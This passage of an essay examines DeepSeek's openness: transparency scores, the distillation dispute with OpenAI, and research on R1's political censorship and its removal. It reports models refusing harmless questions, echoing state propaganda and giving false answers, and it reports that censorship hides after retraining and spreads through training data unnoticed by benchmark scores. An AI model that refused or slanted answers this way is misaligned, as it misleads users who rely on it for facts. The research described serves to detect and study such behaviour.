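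*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by a team led from Stanford University (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), used a broader measure. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 about the resources that went into a company's leading model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use and effects. DeepSeek got 32 points for R1, according to the project's summary (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). OpenAI got 35 for o3, the successor to o1, 14 fewer than it got the year before.

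OpenAI earned at most 3 of the 34 points for resources and none of the 4 for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. DeepSeek did better on both, so OpenAI's small lead must have come from other categories. OpenAI did earn points for paying people who report flaws and for disclosing how long it keeps users' data. These are good practices, but they have little to do with what Fan was praising.

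The procedure also differed. OpenAI filed its own report, whereas the Stanford-led team compiled DeepSeek's from public documents. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Discussions with companies about their draft scores also raised the average by almost ten points. The difference in procedure could easily explain a three-point gap.

The narrowest of the measures comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025), which awards up to 6 points for how freely people can get and use a model and up to 12 for disclosure of data and methods. In its scoring guide, V3.2 and the larger gpt-oss both get zero for pre-training data and zero for the data used in later training. V3.2 gets 2 out of 3 for describing its methods. The firm credits gpt-oss with open weights and a free licence but "minimal disclosure otherwise". Its current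 leaderboard converts the points to a scale of 100, on which the best Olmo models have 89 and o3 has 6, equivalent to one point out of 18.

The rankings differ mainly because they measure different things. Stanford's index includes a company's conduct, so a closed company with well-documented policies can score higher than one that gives its model away. The other two focus on the model and its documentation, but they rate different DeepSeek models and weight the components differently. None of them measures how much other researchers learned from a release. By that measure, R1 would probably beat anything OpenAI has published since GPT-2. Neither company has released its training data, the most valuable thing either has withheld.

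### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

In late January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. If so, the company that people were calling the real OpenAI had relied partly on OpenAI's work.

DeepSeek responded in the enlarged version of *DeepSeek-R1* that V3-Base had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added. It conceded that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base might have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. But it denied deliberately including such text in the final phase of pre-training.

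Two facts suggest that DeepSeek did not copy its models' reasoning from o1. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, so DeepSeek could not have copied it directly. DeepSeek also tried its method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. The method therefore works on a model that cannot have seen o1's answers, although this does not prove that V3-Base had not seen them.

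DeepSeek's denial covers only pre-training. R1 also learned from about 200,000 general examples, some of which DeepSeek took from V3's unpublished fine-tuning data. DeepSeek has admitted that text from OpenAI's models got into V3-Base's training data, but it has not been established that DeepSeek put it there on purpose or used more of it later. Publishing the data would help settle the question, so withholding it weakens DeepSeek's defence.

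Many people had little sympathy for OpenAI because it had trained its own models on other people's writing without asking. The charge of hypocrisy is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of what DeepSeek did. The dispute matters more for DeepSeek's originality than for its openness, since anyone could still download R1 even if OpenAI were entirely right.

### DeepSeek's reasons and its later releases

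The R1 paper, which lists DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng as an author, says the company released the weights to help "the open-source community and industry ecosystem", and the smaller models to give more people access to powerful AI that uses less energy. Liang had also talked in interviews about proving what Chinese engineers could do. DeepSeek can serve all of these aims without publishing any training data, and its later releases have also included weights but not training data.

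DeepSeek released V3.2 with open weights and a partial account of the methods, but no data. In April 2026 it released two V4 models with open weights. V4 Pro ranked second among open-weight models in tests by Artificial Analysis, behind Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed V4 Pro as one of three new models that were comparable to leading closed ones at between half and a sixth of the price. DeepSeek was still updating the V4 family in the summer.

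But DeepSeek's models have become harder to run privately. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, says the August version of V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters, about two and a half times as many as R1. He was more excited by Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion parameters and scored only one point lower on the same index. The Qwen model is more useful for someone who wants to run a model on their own machine, even though DeepSeek's weights are just as free to download. DeepSeek's DeepInfer software makes large models cheaper to serve, but mainly for companies that already have a lot of chips.

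## Whether censorship defeats the claim to openness

On 24 January 2025, four days after DeepSeek released R1, a user on X posted a clip of DeepSeek's chatbot censoring itself in real time when asked about China's leader, Xi Jinping. The post gained more than 16,000 likes in three days. The next day, a Reddit user posted a screen recording of the chatbot doing the same when asked about Tiananmen Square, the centre of the pro-democracy protests that the Chinese army crushed in 1989. The recording got over 9,800 upvotes in two days, according to Know Your Meme. By 27 January, Fortune (2025) was reporting that many people outside China were encountering Chinese censorship for the first time.

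Critics of the saying used the clips to argue that a model whose answers omit facts at a government's demand cannot carry on the mission of OpenAI's founders, who wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole. Publishing the weights does not by itself answer this objection, which is about the model's output.

How much censorship weakens the claim to openness depends partly on where it happens. DeepSeek's app can filter what the model writes. DeepSeek can also train refusals and slanted answers into the weights, so that they appear in every downloaded copy. But other companies can retrain the weights, so their versions may behave differently.

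### What Chinese law requires

The Chinese government issued its Interim Measures for generative AI services in the summer of 2023. Article 4 requires such services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Article 21 sets penalties under the country's cybersecurity and data laws. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to the think tank CEIAS.

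To register, a company must submit its guidelines for vetting training data, its test questions and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, according to *Guided Intelligence* by Colville, Yang and colleagues. The regulator does not publish its exact criteria. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* reports that the regulator can also punish a company for content the company did not know was illegal. Some topics are too sensitive for the government to list publicly.

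Companies therefore have good reason to censor too much. For example, Pan and Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that DeepSeek refused to answer a tourist's question about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

The rules require companies to prevent banned content both by screening it and by retraining their models. Screening affects only the company's own service, but retraining changes the weights that people download.

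### The app and the downloaded weights

R1 would write out its reasoning on a sensitive question until a message that it could not answer replaced the whole text, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. A language model can only add text, so the deletion must have come from the software around it. DeepSeek's interface for developers also had a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested it with 646 politically sensitive topics, and some requests returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Fewer than 2% got no answer at all.

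Anyone who runs R1 privately escapes these filters, but the downloaded copy still contains whatever DeepSeek trained into it.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that R1 censored extensively. They drew up 96 topics from material that censors had removed from the Chinese internet, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 30 questions on each. They counted an answer as censored if R1 skipped its reasoning and either refused or recited a stock statement in China's favour. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. The least censored topic was the Great Leap Forward, which caused a famine, and R1 still censored two-thirds of the questions on it.

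The researchers also collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models had not flagged as harmful. R1 answered 97% of them with the stock statement rather than a refusal. When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 censored nearly all of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. These figures don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter censorship, because the researchers kept only prompts that R1 had censored. R1 showed no sign of censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects.

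The law does not fully explain how heavily DeepSeek censored R1. DeepSeek's earlier model, V3, censored only 13% of the same prompts. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B clearly refused just 13 of the 10,000 when the researchers ran it themselves, although the version on Alibaba's website was much stricter. Alibaba seems to have relied more on a filter, and DeepSeek could perhaps have done the same and released less censored weights.

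### How DeepSeek compares with Western models

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, up to 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, while the American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

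All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but a model's country of origin mattered more than the language. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the cause is political rather than a general weakness of the Chinese models. Pan and Xu caution that they have not proved that regulation caused the difference. They tested the models through developer interfaces, so their results may not match what people see in an app.

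Counting refusals misses much of the censorship. R1 scored zero in both Chinese and English on a ten-question test about Taiwan's sovereignty, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). R1's reasoning included the line "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that human readers found propaganda framing in 78% of R1's Chinese answers to 32 sensitive questions, and factual errors in 34%.

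The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, NIST, has also tested DeepSeek's models. Its September 2025 report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, says that they echoed four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The absolute rates were lower than this ratio might suggest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1, the newest DeepSeek model tested, echoed such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones in one dataset.

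The US government had an obvious interest in the result. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates" and to call relying on foreign AI dangerous. The framing therefore calls for caution, but university researchers also found a bias in the same direction. In December, using a larger set of questions, CAISI described R1-0528, an update of R1, as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. In Chinese, the model agreed with roughly 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

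DeepSeek's newer models still censor. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) included no censorship results, but *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested the V4 family that summer. V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests based on benign claims but only 18% of those based on claims critical of China, the widest gap among 19 models. V4 Pro's gap was 55 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more willing to help with the claims critical of China than with the benign ones.

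English-language tests can make Chinese models look less censored than they are. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models deflected, for example by sending the user to official channels, in 23% of their political answers in Chinese but only 2% of those in English.

### R1 1776

Defenders of DeepSeek reply that outsiders can inspect open weights, measure the bias and remove it. Researchers have done some of this. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports a pattern of activity inside a DeepSeek-R1 model that corresponded to agreement with the Chinese government. The researchers strengthened and weakened this pattern to see how the model's answers to 30 sensitive questions changed.

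The best-known attempt to remove the censorship is R1 1776, which the American AI search company Perplexity released within weeks of R1. Perplexity said it could not use R1's reasoning without first dealing with the model's bias, eWeek reported, and chose the name to signal a commitment to freedom of information. According to Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the company identified about 300 censored topics, retrained R1 with 40,000 prompts in several languages, and then checked the result on more than 1,000 examples using human annotators and AI judges.

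Independent tests mostly confirmed that the refusals were gone. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in R1 1776's answers to any of their 10,000 prompts. But they also compared 600 of those answers with ones they had induced the original R1 to give. OpenAI's o3 judged the original more accurate in 62.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 58%. AI judges can be wrong about facts, but R1 1776 clearly made at least one error, describing the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests.

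Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion parameters, discussed Tiananmen Square normally at full precision. When they compressed it, which makes a model cheaper to run, it again refused to discuss Tiananmen and other subjects sensitive to the Communist Party. Perplexity had tested the full-precision version but was serving customers the compressed one, and had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The retraining had apparently suppressed the refusals without erasing them. This matters for private users because many can run a large model only in compressed form.

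### The limits of retraining

Retraining does not help people who use DeepSeek's app, because they get the model that DeepSeek serves, with its filter. The app has a claimed total of more than 600 million users, according to *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders. And few outsiders can retrain the full model. Naseh and colleagues said the computing needed was beyond the means of academic researchers.

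Training a smaller model on DeepSeek's outputs is cheaper, and the smaller model may not reproduce the censorship. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the American company CTGT did this with V4 Flash. V4 Flash answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. CTGT's model answered that the state had held them in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models and could not explain why the censorship had not carried over.

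R1's censorship can carry over to models trained on its answers. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples. A model they trained on this set censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science barely fell, so a company that checked only those scores would not notice the censorship.

Slanted answers are harder to detect than refusals. In a study funded by a Swedish government agency, Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of which had built on Chinese models. None of the models was completely free of official Chinese messaging, and versions of DeepSeek that developers advertised as uncensored still gave guided answers. The study was qualitative, so it does not show how common the problem is. CEIAS points to a less obvious risk, citing the security firm CrowdStrike's finding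 that R1's political training may make some of the code it writes less secure.

Even when outsiders find a refusal, they cannot always explain it. Rager and colleagues note that a developer may have deliberately trained the model to refuse, or the model may have generalised from other examples. Telling these apart requires the training data, which DeepSeek has not published.

### Do Western models do the same?

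DeepSeek's defenders often answer that American chatbots refuse things too. Users complain that ChatGPT will not recite copyrighted lyrics or summarise a novel that mentions suicide, and X suspended Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, after it accused the United States and Israel of genocide in Gaza. Some refusals about China are ordinary safety measures. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an older collection of 1,156 prompts on Chinese political subjects, largely because the prompts asked for something harmful.

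Western models are not free of Chinese propaganda either. Fortune (2026) reported on research in *Nature* into how Chinese state-controlled media gets into the training data for models built outside China. But the research did not show that Beijing had deliberately manipulated any American model.

Yaqiu Wang, who studies free expression at the University of Chicago, told ChinaFile that comparing the two kinds of restriction is a "false equivalence". She said that American restrictions are typically about safety and are open to public debate, at least in principle, whereas the Chinese state imposes its own with no appeal. Intentions are hard to prove, though, and a company whose chatbot refuses to recite lyrics is probably trying to avoid lawsuits. The restrictions differ more clearly in whom they protect. The Chinese government is suppressing facts about its own conduct and can punish companies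 that reveal them. People in China also have few alternatives, because the same regulator oversees public chatbots there and the government has blocked ChatGPT since 2023.

### Open release and open speech

Censorship does little to undermine DeepSeek's claim to an open release. People can download R1, study what it refuses to say and publish a version that says it, none of which they could do with o1. Jim Fan's praise for DeepSeek's published research still holds for the same reason. Censorship bears on openness only through the training data, which DeepSeek has not published and which would help to show how it taught the model to censor.

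Censorship defeats any claim that DeepSeek stands for open speech, and it weakens the claim that DeepSeek is carrying on a mission to benefit everyone. Many users don't mind. One said on Reddit that China's internal matters were not their concern and wrote, "I would just like some computer plz". A programmer who wants help with code can benefit from R1 however it answers questions about Tiananmen. But Pan and Xu point out that censorship does most harm to people who know little about a subject and ask a chatbot to learn about it. These people are also the least likely to notice a false answer or know to look for a retrained version.
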